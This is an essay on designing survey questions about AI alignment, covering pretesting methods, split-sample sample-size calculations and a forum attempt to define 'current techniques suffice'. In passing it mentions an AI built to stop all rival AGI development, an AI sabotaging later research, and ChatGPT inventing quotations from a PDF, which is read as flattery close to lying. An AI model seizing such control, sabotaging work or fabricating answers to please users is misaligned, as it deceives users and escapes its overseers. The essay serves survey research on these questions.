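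A commenter on *Alignment will happen by default. What's next*, a forum post from November 2025, lists some conditions that would still have to hold after someone found a way to align today's kind of AI. Every other developer would have to believe that the method works and adopt it. No developer could train misaligned models for internal jobs such as generating training data. AI researchers would have to avoid inventing a new kind of AI on which the method fails. The "method known" draft allows any of these conditions to fail, while the "all powerful systems aligned" draft rules out all such failures.

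### Trying the wording on people

In a think-aloud interview, a respondent says whatever comes to mind while reading and answering the question, and the interviewer does little except remind them to keep talking. The designer listens for how the respondent interprets the condition, such as whether they picture one company or all of them, or reason that a world with a solution must have been careful. AI Impacts already tests its survey this way. A handful of interviews can reveal that a misreading exists, though not how common it is.

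Sending a draft to colleagues is less reliable. Rob Bensinger said that nobody who looked at his drafts had expressed confusion about whether "drastically less" meant a large share of the future's value or a large absolute amount, but one reader of the results still couldn't tell after several rereads. As Bensinger acknowledged, people can misunderstand without commenting, often because they haven't noticed another interpretation. Presser and colleagues write that survey researchers all agree that pretesting is important but often neglect it, and that little is known about whether it improves questionnaires.

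A split sample measures how much the wording affects answers. The designer randomly assigns half of the respondents a question that says "if alignment is solved" and the other half a version that defines "solved". Because the assignment is random, a difference between the two halves' answers that is too large to be chance must come from the wording.

Suppose the designer expects average answers of 10% and 20%, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The number of people needed in each half is roughly:

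n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

Here d is the difference between the averages, and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary within each half. If d is 10 percentage points and s is 20, each half needs about 63 people. If s is 30, each half needs about 141. If 10% and 20% are instead shares of respondents, such as those who put the risk above 50%, each half needs (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) / 0.1², or 196 people.

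Surveys of specialists are often too small to compare two wordings by splitting the respondents into groups. Bensinger's survey had 44 respondents. If the standard deviation of their answers were 30 points, comparing two halves of 22 would reliably detect only differences of about 25 points or more. The AI Impacts survey, with 2,778 respondents, could easily test several wordings.

A small survey can ask the same people twice, first without a definition and then with one. *Promoting Uniform Question Understanding in Today's and Tomorrow's Surveys* describes studies that measure understanding by how much answers change between a first and second interview. If the changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, about 31 people are enough to detect an average change of 10 points. But people might change their minds for other reasons, or repeat their first answer to look consistent. In the household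 survey, Conrad and Schober accounted for unrelated changes by giving 118 people the standard interview both times. Adding such a group offsets some of the reduction in sample size that comes from asking the same people twice.

Neither design shows which wording people understood correctly. Two wordings can produce the same average if one raises some respondents' answers and lowers others', so the designer should read the one-line explanations too.

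### An attempt to pin down "current techniques suffice"

*Alignment will happen by default* claims that intent alignment "is basically happening" and that existing tools "will probably suffice". One commenter tried to turn this claim into a question people could answer, asking whether a leading company could build an AI that would stop everyone else from building AGI until 2125, otherwise disturb human life as little as possible, and then destroy itself. The company would have to rely on current alignment methods, "their reasonable descendants", and further ideas "drawn from the same distribution".

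The commenter specified many details that survey writers leave out: the company is as careful and competent as today's leading companies, its rivals freeze for about six months when they are close to the same capability, and no government intervenes.

Three people answered, each with something different in mind. One put the chance of success below 50%, partly because the company would have to win a race, which would leave less for safety, and partly because the AI would have to behave well for a century. This person thought the real challenge was to build an AI that can take over each stage of research without sabotaging the next, which would be easier. Another put the chance that alignment would fail at only about 5%, but didn't believe any company could gain such an advantage over the rest of the world. The third thought the project was technologically feasible and worried more about people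 making bad decisions.

They also disagreed about whom the AI would obey. The person who gave less than 50% argued that an AI acting against humanity could not be corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction. The person who worried about bad decisions replied that such an AI could be corrigible to its developers while stopping everyone else.

The attempt got stuck on what counts as a current technique. One reply pointed out that safety researchers already pursue dozens of approaches, and that their work will look very different in a couple of decades, so "drawn from the same distribution" could cover almost anything. The commenter also wanted to ban the company from using AI for alignment research while letting it use AI to build more capable systems, but couldn't cleanly separate the two, since an AI that designs its successor may think about the successor's values. Even a clairvoyant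 who knew everything the company did couldn't say whether it had followed the rules.

The phrase "by default" was just as vague. One participant gave alignment by default a probability of about 40%, using "default" to mean that hundreds of very smart people work on it day and night. *Senses of alignment by default* distinguishes the view that market incentives are enough from a weaker view that normal levels of concern about safety are also needed. These meanings involve different amounts of effort, so one person could give each a different P(S).

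The participants couldn't agree whether existing systems are aligned. One had asked ChatGPT for quotations from a PDF it couldn't read, and it made them up. This person thought the answers looked optimised to please, which they considered close to lying. Others called it hallucination, a failure of ability rather than intent. The argument continued after several people tried the same file. In September 2026 somebody added that the post "has not aged well", but its defenders could disagree because there was no agreed test.

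A stricter version could allow any amount of AI help but only methods published before December 2025. The clairvoyant could check that, but few developers in 2035 would restrict themselves to ten-year-old methods, so hardly anyone would care about the answer.

### What precision costs

Respondents often skip long definitions. One of the researchers behind the 2021 survey of risk scenarios remarked that respondents often don't read the clarifications. *Improving Understanding of Survey Questions with Multimodal Clarification* (Spiegelman and Conrad, 2025) tested this in a web survey of 1,014 people. Judging by the time spent on each page, people read a definition 29% of the time when it was a dense paragraph and 65% when it was a few short bullet points. For the opening question, the figures were 55% and 88%, so the most important definition should come first.

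The definitions moved answers towards the intended meaning, but only by about a tenth of a standard deviation on average. Short bullets with a short recording did somewhat better. These respondents earned a dollar for answering questions about topics like television, and AI researchers might read more closely. Even so, the three definitions in the model questions are probably near the limit of what a busy person will absorb.

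Every added detail also makes the condition less likely. If a condition has five parts, each with an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole condition has a 33% chance, or 8% if each part has a 60% chance. Respondents then have to imagine an unusual world, and the check against P(D) becomes less useful. With P(S) at 2%, raising the residual risk from 5% to 50% adds less than one percentage point to the total, so a careless answer could pass the check.

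A precise condition may also exclude cases that matter. Under the "method known" draft, a method found in March 2050 counts as a failure. Someone who thinks alignment comes in degrees may find any threshold arbitrary. The designer can ask about two dates or two thresholds and see whether the answers differ much.

If a question replaces alignment with something a judge can observe, such as an expert panel's verdict, people may dispute whether the panel was fair. Prediction markets need such a substitute to decide whom to pay. A survey about 2100 has no bets to settle, so its condition can include facts that no judge will ever be able to verify.
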